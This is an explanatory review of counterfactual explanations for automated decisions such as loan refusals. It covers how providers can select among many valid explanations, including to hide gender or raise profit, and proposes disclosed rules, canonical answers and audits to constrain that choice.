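# Making the selection of counterfactual explanations auditable

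## What does a provider choose when it explains a decision by a counterfactual?

A counterfactual explanation states changes to an input that would have changed an automated decision. For example, a bank whose software rejects a loan application might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been €10,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. They are appealing partly because the bank can give them without disclosing or simplifying its software. The paper also noted that one decision can have several counterfactuals. The bank usually chooses which to give the applicant.

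The decision comes from a model, a function f learned from past cases. It takes an input x (a list of features such as income, age and years in work) and returns a decision f(x), here "grant" or "refuse". A counterfactual for x is any input e for which f(e) differs from f(x), and the explanation reports how e differs from x. The provider, such as a bank or an employer, produces and selects the explanation. The recipient is the person who has to rely on it, and an auditor is a third party who checks explanations on behalf of recipients or the public.

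Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, write the task as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find, among all inputs e with f(e) ≠ f(x), the one with the smallest penalty, where the penalty measures how poor e is as an explanation of x. The result depends on the provider's choices, because the provider decides what goes into the penalty, how to search for its minimum, and often which f to use.

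### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Most penalties use three measures. Proximity is the total size of the change, usually the sum of the changes in all features or the straight-line distance between x and e, so asking for €2,000 more income is better than asking for €10,000 more. Sparsity is the number of features that change, so "earn more" is better than "earn more, move house and find a permanent job". Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles people in the data. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) gives the example of advising someone to wait 200 years for a loan, which is implausible.

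Sparsity and proximity can rank counterfactuals differently even in simple cases. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe an applicant aged 25 who earns €25,000. One counterfactual adds €40,000 of income and ten years of age. Another adds 45 years and leaves income unchanged. The second is sparser because it changes only one feature, but the first is closer to the applicant once one rescales income and age to comparable ranges. Without rescaling, a euro counts for as much as a year, and the second is both sparser and closer. A provider that has settled on proximity must therefore still choose units, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

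### Why one decision has many explanations

The existence of many valid counterfactuals for one decision is called multiplicity, and conflict between the measures is only one of its sources. Laugel and colleagues note that sparsity often conflicts with closeness, so a method has to trade the criteria off or rank them. Papers that introduce new methods rarely justify how they do this, and many methods are heuristics with no explicit objective. Plausibility also conflicts with closeness. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) showed that, for a fixed model, a counterfactual with support in the data requires a larger change from the recipient than one that simply minimises the change. Under idealised conditions the larger change is less than twice the smaller, but Pawelczyk and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in practice.

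In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) still finds no single best method and several quality measures that contradict one another. He also reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) includes a table of the results that different algorithms gave for one refused applicant from the Australian Credit data set, which has fourteen features. One algorithm reversed the refusal by changing only the entry for a bank account, and another by changing only the entry for other investments. A third changed all fourteen features, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. All the explanations returned were true of the same model and applicant.

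A single algorithm can also return different counterfactuals for the same decision. Most algorithms do not search the whole space of inputs, so a small change in a parameter or in the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices) can change the result. Goethals and colleagues observe that a provider can rerun such an algorithm until it returns a counterfactual the provider likes.

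The provider also chooses the model, and this choice can determine whether a certain kind of explanation exists. Developers can often train several models that predict about equally well but differ slightly in where they set the boundary between "grant" and "refuse". In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used the German Credit data set to generate counterfactuals for a typical person from a gradient boosted tree, then tested them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half also changed the logistic regression's decision. On a breast cancer data set, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single variable when the model was a linear regression and none when it was a random forest, although the two models had similarly low error.

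*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes variation between models, between methods and between reruns of a single method. The paper is about SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but the distinction also applies to counterfactuals and matters for auditing. An auditor can in principle learn from a provider's documents which model and method it used, but can find out about a discarded run only if someone kept a log. Hinns and colleagues call the complete procedure the explanation specification, which includes the model, data, generation method, ranking criterion, seeds and tie-breaking rule. The provider can wait until it has seen the results to settle anything the specification leaves open.

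### How much room this gives the provider

Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in the German Credit data, using a common black-box model and only 20 features. That number alone does not show that a provider can keep an awkward feature out of its explanation, since all the counterfactuals might include that feature.

Brughmans and colleagues directly tested how a provider can steer the choice of explanation. Their example is a 26-year-old widow in the Adult data set, whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year. One method reversed the prediction by changing only her capital gains, from zero to 8,614. Another changed her to a never-married man of 39 with a master's degree and, inconsistently, the relationship status "wife". A provider that wanted to avoid mentioning sex would give the capital gains explanation.

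In the full study, the researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular data sets, drew 200 cases per data set and ran twelve explanation methods, ten of them counterfactual. This produced 192,000 explanations. For every case, they computed the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out and the share that at least one explanation includes.

| Ten counterfactual methods, average over 40 data sets | Random forest | Neural network |
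|---|---|---|
| Features that at least one explanation leaves out | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Features that at least one explanation includes | 62.1% | 63.3% |

A provider can nearly always keep a given feature out of an explanation by switching methods, and can include a given feature about three times in five. The success rate for including a feature ranges from around 20% on some data sets to 100% on others, but hardly depends on which of the two kinds of model is used.

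Most of the exclusion behind the 99.6% comes from explanations being short. An explanation that changes two features out of twenty automatically leaves out 90% of them, and the sparsest method in the study changed only about 15% of the features on average. The other methods make it possible to avoid the few features that the short explanation did name, which are the ones a provider might worry about. The 99.6% average also treats all features alike, however much the model relies on them, so it is weaker evidence about a feature that was decisive. For example, if only a change of sex would reverse a refusal, no valid counterfactual can leave sex out.

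The study varies only the method, so in another respect it understates the room for choice. Goethals and colleagues list other points where a provider could intervene: the training data, the model, the case data, the parameters, and the choice among repeated runs.

These numbers describe the methods of a few years ago. In the newest measurements, Hinns and colleagues tested whether deliberate selection shows up in the quality of the explanations. Selected explanations mostly look statistically like any others, because the effect of selection on proximity, plausibility and sparsity is often smaller than the ordinary variability that comes from an open specification. A provider therefore has a lot of room to choose which explanation to give, and it is hard for outsiders to detect when it has done so deliberately.

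### Whose interests the choice serves

Multiplicity is a defect only in some settings. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, in which provider and recipient want the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want to find its mistakes, and having several explanations to choose from helps them. But when a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who suspects discrimination, the bank can foresee that she may use the explanation against it, so it has a strong reason to prefer one that gives her nothing to contest.

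The applicant also cannot object that the explanation is untrue. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so no valid counterfactual is more correct than another. They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model for discrimination directly, and that without query access an examiner cannot check whether the explanations relate to the model at all.

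This seems right as advice to examiners, but it helps the recipient less, because she has no access to the model and must act on the one statement she gets. Although there is no fact about which counterfactual is the real reason, the provider can still be held to a standard. If it has committed to a ranking in advance, there is a fact about whether it gave the top-ranked counterfactual.

An invented case from Hinns and colleagues shows the difference. Bob's loan model uses income, gender and years worked. It refuses Alice, and Bob tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted. Bob's explanation was true, but Alice would also have been accepted if she had identified as male, and Bob had stated a preference for explanations that change fewer features. By that standard, he should have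 given her the explanation about gender. Hinns and colleagues call it cherry-picking when a provider gives an explanation other than the one the governing rule ranks first.

Bob could have given a more respectable reason for leaving sex out of his explanations. Some algorithms, including the widely used DiCE, let the provider specify which features an explanation may mention. Excluding sex makes the advice more practical, since telling loan applicants to change their sex doesn't help them, but Goethals and colleagues note that it also ensures the explanations will never reveal sex discrimination. A recipient who wants to do better next time needs different counterfactuals from one who wants to challenge the decision, and a provider can cite the first recipient's needs to justify withholding what would help the second.

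Hiding a sensitive feature is the motive that researchers have studied most, under the name of fairwashing. Goethals and colleagues collect several more:

- avoiding blame, as when the maker of a self-driving car picks the explanation of a crash that points to human error;
- deterring unwanted applicants, by giving a favoured group small and practical suggestions and a disfavoured group large or impossible ones;
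- earning money, as when a rejected job applicant hears that knowing Python would have got her an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course.

The deterrence case is especially difficult for an auditor because the model itself may treat both groups identically, with the provider discriminating only in its choice of explanation. Goethals and colleagues present all of these cases as scenarios and give no evidence that a real provider has done any of them. They allow that some providers might select explanations with good intentions, for instance to avoid repeating a stereotype, but they doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision.

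### Choosing explanations for profit

A provider need not have anything to hide in order to select in its own favour. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, treat the selection as an optimisation problem for the decision-maker and recommend solving it. They model a game in which the bank moves first. It gives each refused person one target profile that would secure acceptance, and the person adopts the profile if the cost of changing is no greater than the gain in her chance of acceptance. The bank's expected profit, after everyone has responded, is the average over the population of

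π(x) · (P(y = 1 | x) − γ),

where π(x) is the probability that the bank accepts someone with features x, P(y = 1 | x) is the probability that such a person repays, and γ is the repayment rate at which lending breaks even. It follows that the bank should look at all the profiles a person would be willing to adopt and name the one with the highest repayment rate. The cheapest one for her would be a different choice.

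The bank may also want to limit how many distinct explanations it gives, so that outsiders cannot reconstruct its policy. Finding the best set under such a limit is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. But Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that a simple procedure that repeatedly adds the most profitable remaining explanation achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum profit. They also let the bank adjust its acceptance policy at the same time. The optimal policy then rejects some applicants who clear the break-even rate, because a rejection with the right explanation moves them to an even safer profile.

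They tested both versions on about 1.27 million loans from the lending platform LendingClub and on 30,000 credit card holders, with simulated responses. Both were more profitable than giving people the counterfactual that was easiest for them to reach. One student in the credit card data had an estimated 16% risk of default. Under the easiest explanation, she would have had to cut her monthly bill by about $150, lowering the risk to 13%. Under the profitable one, she would have had to cut it by about $400, lowering the risk to 11%. In the same data, the most profitable set of explanations left out people over 60 entirely until the researchers added a constraint that reserved explanations for every age group.

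Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend the practice by arguing that the harder target leaves the student better off in the long run. It may, but their argument assumes that people who take on the features of reliable payers become equally reliable, and they admit this assumption is likely to fail in practice. The defence also depends on the student not being asked. In their model, she knows neither the bank's policy nor the explanations other people receive, and she would have accepted the $150 target just as readily.

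In 2023, Goethals and colleagues called for compulsory disclosure of explanation methods and settings, together with independent audits. Hinns and colleagues now prioritise reproducibility, standardisation and procedural constraints over detecting selection afterwards. Four constraints are the main candidates. A provider could disclose in advance the rule by which it ranks counterfactuals and commit to giving the top-ranked one. A regulator or standards body could fix a canonical counterfactual for every case, leaving the provider nothing to select. An auditor could rerun the stated procedure and compare the result with the explanation the recipient received. Or the provider could commit cryptographically to its model and rule, and attach to each explanation a proof that it used them, without revealing either.

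## What does a disclosed selection rule prevent?

Under the mildest of the four constraints, the provider chooses its own selection rule but must disclose it and follow it. To hold a bank to its rule, an auditor needs to know exactly what it means for an explanation to rank first and which other candidates it was compared with.

### The definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues give a definition precise enough for the purpose. Let x be the case, 𝓕 the set of trained models the provider considers, and 𝓐 the set of explanation methods it considers. For one method A and one model f, A_f(x) is the single counterfactual that A returns when the provider runs it on f for the case x. The results of all such pairings make up the admissible explanation space:

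E(x) = { A_f(x) : f ∈ 𝓕, A ∈ 𝓐 }

The utility u assigns each candidate e a number u(x, e), which is higher for better explanations. The ranking, rank_x, then gives every candidate its own position. A candidate with higher utility always comes before one with lower utility, and a fixed tie-breaking rule orders candidates with equal utility. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

rank_x(e) > 1.

If a method uses randomness, each random seed counts as a separate method. A provider that runs one program with fifty seeds and keeps one result has therefore chosen from up to fifty candidates, and the ones it discarded still belong to the space.

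A provider's motive doesn't affect whether it has cherry-picked. A bank cherry-picks if it gives the second-ranked explanation, even out of kindness, but not if it gives the top-ranked one, however much that explanation conceals. The test also excludes candidates that none of the listed methods would find. Hinns and colleagues also assume that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the outcome, though the second assumption is harder to secure.

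### Five candidates for one refusal

The main example is a loan model with four features. The refused applicant is a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The bank's methods produce five candidate counterfactuals, each of which the model would have accepted.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by sparsity | Scaled distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
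| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Suppose the bank's rule is sparsity, so u(x, e) is minus the number of changed features, and ties go to the lower-numbered candidate. Then e1 ranks first because it changes only income and gender, and the bank is cherry-picking if it gives any other candidate.

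The bank would rather not tell a woman that she would have got the loan if she were a man earning €3,000 more. Only e2 and e3 leave gender unchanged. Hinns and colleagues have the provider avoid this by giving e4, but e4 changes gender too. If the bank gives her e2 or e3, anyone with the rule and the table can show by counting that the bank broke the rule.

A binding rule also lets the applicant learn from what she did not receive. If she gets e3 from a bank that actually follows sparsity, she can infer that the bank found no counterfactual with only one or two changes, so it found none that changed gender alone, or gender and income. Without the rule, she could have inferred nothing about gender from e3. She can conclude that the model has no such counterfactuals for her only if the bank's method checks every possible input, because a heuristic search could have missed them.

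### A rule announced after the fact

Now suppose the bank looks at the five candidates first and announces its rule afterwards. It says that it ranks by straight-line distance. To make the features comparable, it rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Income then runs from €25,000 to €35,000 and age from 30 to 35, while a change of gender or of job type counts as 1. The two leading candidates come out as

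e1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

The bank gives her e3, which ranks first by 0.019, and gender no longer appears in the explanation. An auditor who checks the arithmetic will find it correct.

Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for when a provider hides part of its true specification, here its actual utility, so that the chosen explanation looks compliant. The distance measure is legitimate, and they point out that it can be preferable to sparsity when sparsity produces many ties, as it does in this table. If the bank had announced it a year earlier, e3 would have been the correct explanation. The honest bank and the dishonest one publish the same rule and give the same explanation. They differ only in when they chose the rule, so an auditor needs to know that date as much as the rule's content.

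Late disclosure still prevents some choices. Both e2 and e3 require a permanent job, but e2 also requires €5,000 more income and five more years of age, while e3 requires €1,000 and one year. No distance on which bigger changes count for more can place e2 ahead of e3. For the same reason, e4 can never rank ahead of e1, nor e5 ahead of e3. A bank that has to justify its choice by such a distance, even afterwards, can defend only e1 or e3. It can't discourage the applicant with the needlessly hard target in e2 unless it adds another criterion, such as plausibility, but it can still hide gender by choosing e3.

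To remove the remaining choice, the bank has to fix its rule before it can compute the candidates. In practice, it has to do this before the application arrives, because a bank with both the application and the model can try as many rules as it likes. A dated public filing or a cryptographic commitment would prove the timing. The bank could still study its past applicants and adopt a rule that seldom selects explanations mentioning gender, but it could no longer switch rules between applicants.

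An early announcement also doesn't restrict what the provider does in private afterwards. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a sender that publicly commits to one experiment, can then secretly run more, and discloses only the outcomes it likes. Only the sender knows how many extra experiments it can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after running its ideal experiment, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than it would if it could bind itself fully. This suggests that a provider of explanations may itself gain from a rule that demonstrably excludes further runs.

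### What the rule has to fix

A bank that discloses only "sparsity" as its selection criterion leaves most of its procedure unspecified. Hinns and colleagues want providers to disclose the whole explanation specification, and the loan example shows why each part matters.

| Part of the rule | What the provider can do if the rule leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Model version | Generate the explanation from a similar model with more convenient counterfactuals |
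| Method | Try several algorithms and keep the one that leaves gender out |
| Metric | Decide between sparsity and distance after seeing who wins |
| Scaling | Choose the units, or the set of people from which the units come |
| Constraints | Forbid changes to gender, which removes e1, e4 and e5 |
| Compute budget | Stop searching as soon as a convenient candidate turns up |
| Seeds | Rerun a randomised method and discard the awkward results |
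| Tie-breaking | Pick freely among equally ranked candidates |

In the example, the candidates set the scale, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one more run produced a sixth candidate with a permanent job and an income of €45,000. It would lose badly on distance, but it would stretch the income scale to €20,000 and put e1 back ahead of e3. The bank could therefore decide whether e1 or e3 wins by keeping or deleting a result it never meant to use. A rule that takes its scale from a named, fixed data set prevents this.

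Constraints work differently, because a provider can disclose them honestly and still leave gender out. If the bank forbids changes to gender, only e2 and e3 remain in the admissible space. They tie on sparsity, and the tie goes to e2 because it has the lower number, so the bank is not cherry-picking when it gives e2. Disclosing the constraint warns the applicant that the bank never proposes a change of gender, so she won't infer anything from the absence of one.

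Seeds and budgets matter because they can affect where a heuristic search stops. The random version of DiCE replaces one of the applicant's features with a value from someone else in the training data, then tries two features, then more, until the decision changes. It returns the first success, which depends on the seed. Hinns and colleagues recommend that policy fix the seeds in advance, or that the protocol combine results from several. They also want the budget stated in evaluations or iterations. A limit in seconds allows more search on a faster computer, so a provider that must use one should also report its hardware.

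The tie-breaking rule could decide this case. If the bank added up the scaled changes instead of taking the straight-line distance, e1 (0.3 + 1) and e3 (0.1 + 1 + 0.2) would tie at 1.3. The rule would then determine whether the applicant heard about gender. Ranking by candidate number, as Hinns and colleagues do, is safe only if the bank cannot choose the numbering. They accept that any tie-breaking rule is arbitrary, and they regard frequent ties as a sign that the utility is too coarse.

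### When less discretion means more information

Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study a version of this problem in economics. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, they consider a party that can verifiably disclose some of its private information but not all of it. They show that under certain circumstances, rules that limit the party's discretion over what to disclose make disclosure more informative and improve decisions.

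Antic and Chakraborty (2022), in *Selected Facts*, summarise the model. A sender has several signals, each favourable or unfavourable, and can reveal only one. It cannot forge a signal, and whatever signals it has, it wants the receiver to believe that many are favourable. If it may choose freely, it shows a favourable signal whenever it has one, so the receiver learns only whether there was at least one.

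The remedy is to put the signals in a fixed order, which can be arbitrary. If the sender then reveals the third signal, the receiver concludes that the first two were unfavourable. The sender therefore does best to reveal its earliest favourable signal, and the receiver can infer from its position how many unfavourable signals came before it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver has to guess which. In one version, favourable signals are rare. A good firm gets one with probability 50% and a bad firm with probability 10%. In the other version, they are common, with probabilities of 90% for a good firm and 50% for a bad one. The table shows how often a receiver who reasons perfectly guesses correctly.

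| What the firm may reveal | Favourable signals rare | Favourable signals common |
|---|---|---|
| Its only signal | 70% | 70% |
| Any one of 3 signals | 80% | 56% |
| Any one of 10 signals | 67% | 50% |
| Any one of 50 signals | 50% | 50% |
| One of 10 signals, in a fixed order | 80% | 70% |

If favourable signals are common, any freedom the firm has to choose which signals to show harms the receiver. A little freedom helps the receiver when favourable signals are rare, because bad firms often have none to show, and this reveals that they are bad. Too much freedom destroys the information in both cases. Showing signals in a fixed order preserves it without reducing the number of signals the firm holds.

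In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) credit Fishman and Hagerty with showing that informativeness need not rise or fall steadily with the number of signals, and with finding conditions under which it eventually drops to zero. Farina and colleagues extend both results to signals with more than two values and to senders that can reveal more than one signal. Having more signals to choose from makes it easier for a sender in a bad state to imitate one in a good state, but it also means that a sender with only weak evidence to show reveals its bad state more clearly.

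Selection can also make evidence more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest of several noisy measurements with a single random one. The highest is more informative if the noise is normally distributed and less informative if it is exponentially distributed. Selection pushes the measurement up in both cases, and a receiver who knows this can correct for it. The selected measurement is more informative if selection also makes it vary less, which happens when very large upward errors are rare enough. For a single measurement with additive noise whose distribution function is G, more selection always helps the receiver if −log G is log-concave and always harms the receiver if it is log-convex.

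Real receivers are less careful than these, who all draw the right inference from selected evidence. Farina and colleagues ran an experiment with 414 students. Senders saw the colour of an urn and a number of lettered balls drawn from it, then showed some of the balls to a receiver, who had to guess the colour. When the sender had only one ball and showed it, guesses were too optimistic by about 5 points on a scale of 100. When the sender picked one ball out of ten, the error was about 12 points, and with fifty balls it was about 10. So the receivers discounted selected evidence, but not by enough. If refused applicants reason like these students, the case for restricting the provider is stronger.

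A duty to disclose would achieve little by itself. Senders who could choose among ten or fifty balls already showed 95% to 100% of the balls they were allowed to show. Likewise, a bank with a hundred true counterfactuals loses nothing when the law makes it provide one, because it can still choose which.

Another remedy is to require more evidence. In the model of Farina and colleagues, this always helps the receiver, whereas reducing the number of signals the sender can choose from has mixed effects. Antic and Chakraborty similarly find that a sender has more trouble getting its preferred decision when it must reveal more facts. But the loan example suggests that this remedy requires more explanations than a binding order, which needs only one. Two of the five candidates avoid gender, so a bank that chose freely could avoid mentioning it until the third explanation. For a model with a hundred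 counterfactuals per applicant, it might take far more.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The provider closely resembles Fishman and Hagerty's sender because it gives one true statement out of many, and its preference among them does not depend on the facts of the case. The ranking serves as the fixed order, so a recipient who gets one candidate can infer that no higher-ranked candidate was available.

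The most relevant version of the model seems to be the one in which favourable signals are common. For a bank that wants to avoid mentioning gender, a favourable signal is a valid counterfactual that leaves gender out. Brughmans and colleagues showed that a provider can nearly always find one by switching methods, so a freely chosen explanation that does not mention gender is weak evidence that gender played no part in the decision.

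The comparison is weaker on the number of candidates. Farina and colleagues assume that both sides know how many signals the sender has, although they show that in the simplest case their main predictions still hold when only the sender knows. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) covers a receiver who cannot verify how much data the sender saw or whether it left any out. The sender can then claim that the state is higher than it is and show data typical of that higher state. This confusion is partly offset when the most informative outcomes separate the states well. A provider has even more freedom, because it can produce new candidates by running its software again.

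Enforcement also differs. In Fishman and Hagerty's model, the receiver's suspicion is enough to uphold the order, because a sender that skips its first favourable signal looks worse. A refused applicant's suspicion doesn't constrain the bank in this way, because the bank has already made its decision and her disbelief does it little harm unless she can turn it into a complaint. Someone other than the recipient therefore needs to check a selection rule for explanations.

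The greatest difference is that the receivers in these models all want to estimate one unknown quantity, and every signal counts for or against the sender. Counterfactuals have no such common scale. The applicant learns more from e1 if she suspects discrimination, and more from e3 if she wants the loan next year. Fishman and Hagerty's result therefore supports the claim that, once the provider is bound to a sparsity rule or a distance rule, the recipient can learn something from the explanations she was not given. It cannot establish that the sparsity rule serves recipients better than the distance rule.

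## Is there one counterfactual that every provider could be required to give?

If providers only have to disclose their selection rule, each one still chooses its own. A regulator could go further and fix a canonical counterfactual, a single answer that one public rule assigns to each case. Two banks running the same model would then have to give the same applicant the same explanation. For this to work, the answer must exist for every case, it must be unique, a computer must be able to find it, and the recipient must be able to use it. A regulator can ensure existence and uniqueness fairly easily. How hard the answer is to find depends on the model, and the recipient often can't rely on the closest counterfactual.

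### Which kind of counterfactual

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study which properties a method for producing counterfactuals can have at the same time. Their example is a model that suggests where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
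| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

An explanation here is a set of values, such as "hot" or "skiing". Amgoud and Cooper define nine properties, which they call axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
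| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | The explanation contains only values that every case with this decision has |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing the values in the explanation, by any others, changes the decision |
| Novelty | The explanation contains only values that the case lacks |
| Strong Validity | No case with these values gets the original decision |
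| Weak Validity | Giving the case these values and leaving the rest alone changes the decision |

They prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of these axioms for every model and every case. One combination is Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. Together these require every friend to have some value, or set of values, whose replacement always changes the plan. Suppose a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema on a freezing day. She still goes if the day turns mild, if she prefers climbing, or if the day turns mild and she prefers skiing, so neither the weather, her preference, nor the two together meet the requirement.

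An invented lender illustrates two more. It considers only whether applicants have a mortgage and whether they have a car loan. It accepts people with exactly one of these and refuses people with neither (no credit history) or both (too much debt). Success, Novelty and Strong Validity would require an explanation made of values that the applicant lacks and that guarantee acceptance for anyone who has them. An applicant with neither loan would have been accepted with a mortgage, but a mortgage doesn't guarantee acceptance, because the lender refuses people who also have a car loan. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty would require one explanation for all refused applicants, made of values that each of them lacks. No such value exists, because some refused applicants have neither loan and others have both.

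The remaining possible combinations give five types of counterfactual. Necessary reasons take the form "if it had not been hot", and sufficient reasons "if it had been mild". The table lists the single-value answers.

| Type | Hot, climbing (beach) | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) | Exists for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | hot | none | none | no |
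| Local necessary | hot | mild; climbing | none | no |
| Global sufficient | mild; freezing | hot; reading | hot | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | mild; freezing | hot; reading | hot | no |
| Credulous sufficient | mild; freezing | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | hot; skiing | yes |

Global reasons apply to everyone who gets a decision. A sceptical sufficient reason has the same guarantee as a global one but contains only values that the friend lacks. A credulous sufficient reason guarantees only that this friend's plan would change if everything else stayed the same. Skiing is a credulous reason for a friend who reads and faces freezing weather, even though a skier on a mild day still goes to the cinema.

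The loan explanations discussed so far are credulous sufficient reasons, and Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce this type. They think necessary reasons suit people better, because "if it had not been hot" is short and covers every alternative. But a necessary reason may not exist for a given applicant, so a regulator who wants an answer for every applicant cannot rely on this type. Global sufficient reasons always exist, but only because a complete description of anyone who got a different decision counts as one. That leaves credulous sufficient reasons as the practical candidate.

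These theorems show that desirable properties conflict, and that "the" counterfactual is ambiguous until someone says which type is meant. A rule can still select a unique answer. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible explanations, puts the valid counterfactuals made of new values above everything else, and returns whatever ranks highest. If the ranking has no ties, the method returns one answer.

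A canonical counterfactual may still not exist in two cases. First, the theorems assume that each feature has finitely many values, and without that limit there may be no closest counterfactual. For example, if a model refuses incomes up to €30,000 and accepts anything above, there is always a closer accepted income: €30,000.001 is closer than €30,000.01, and so on. Counting income in whole euros solves this. Second, if the rule forbids changes to features such as age, some applicants may have no counterfactual left. The canonical answer for them would have to be that no permitted change would have reversed the refusal.

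### Finding the closest one

Most methods use heuristic searches that skip much of the input space. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, note that gradient-based methods can return a counterfactual that is not the closest, or find none when one exists. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, measured such failures on 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. The optimisation method from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* found no valid counterfactual for 8% of predictions by boosted trees and 11% by small neural networks. If a regulator defined the canonical answer as the closest counterfactual, a bank using such a method could break the rule unintentionally.

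Theoretical results give some reason for pessimism about doing better. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results, most of which concern yes/no features. In the table, "polynomial" means that some algorithm always finishes in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete and NP-hard problems, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

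| Model | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial |
| Monotonic model (raising a feature never lowers the score) | polynomial |
| Nearest neighbours, yes/no features | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees | NP-hard |

Even an approximately optimal counterfactual can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues consider a common objective that adds the size of the change to the distance between the model's output and the requested one. They prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest neighbours.

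Compliance is also harder to prove than a violation. For models written as logical formulas, Amgoud and Cooper show that one can quickly confirm that a statement is a valid counterfactual, but that confirming it is the closest is co-NP-complete. An applicant who finds a closer counterfactual has a short proof that the bank broke the rule, while the bank has, in general, no comparably short proof that it followed the rule.

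These results all describe the worst case, and performance on real credit data is much better. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a tree compares each feature with a limited number of thresholds. If no tree splits income between €28,000 and €31,000, all incomes in that range have the same effect on the model's output, so the search needs to consider only a finite set of intervals per feature. The program picks an interval for every feature, works out which leaf of each tree the applicant would reach, requires that the leaves add up to acceptance, and minimises the distance. It rules out groups of combinations that cannot beat the best answer so far, and stops when no others remain.

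They tested this on ten data sets, with random forests of 100 trees. Their constraint program reached a proven optimum in a median time of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set. Integer programming took 6 to 62 seconds on the same forests, and a satisfiability solver was fastest when each tree cast a simple vote. Heuristics for tree ensembles regularly return a larger change than necessary, sometimes more than ten times the smallest one.

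In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Vidal and Ferry (2026) reduce the waiting time further by doing most of the computation once per model. They convert a random forest into an equivalent set of boxes, each with a single decision, and index the boxes so that a program can quickly find the nearest one with the other decision. Once the index was built, exact answers took between a few milliseconds and a fraction of a second on five data sets with 7 to 23 features.

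Neural networks are harder. A solver can represent a network with ReLU units exactly, and Ignatiev and colleagues typically needed under a tenth of a second per explanation for networks with only 24 hidden units, although they did not search for the closest one. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), a paper on verifying the behaviour of deep networks, describes the full integer encoding as too slow for such networks.

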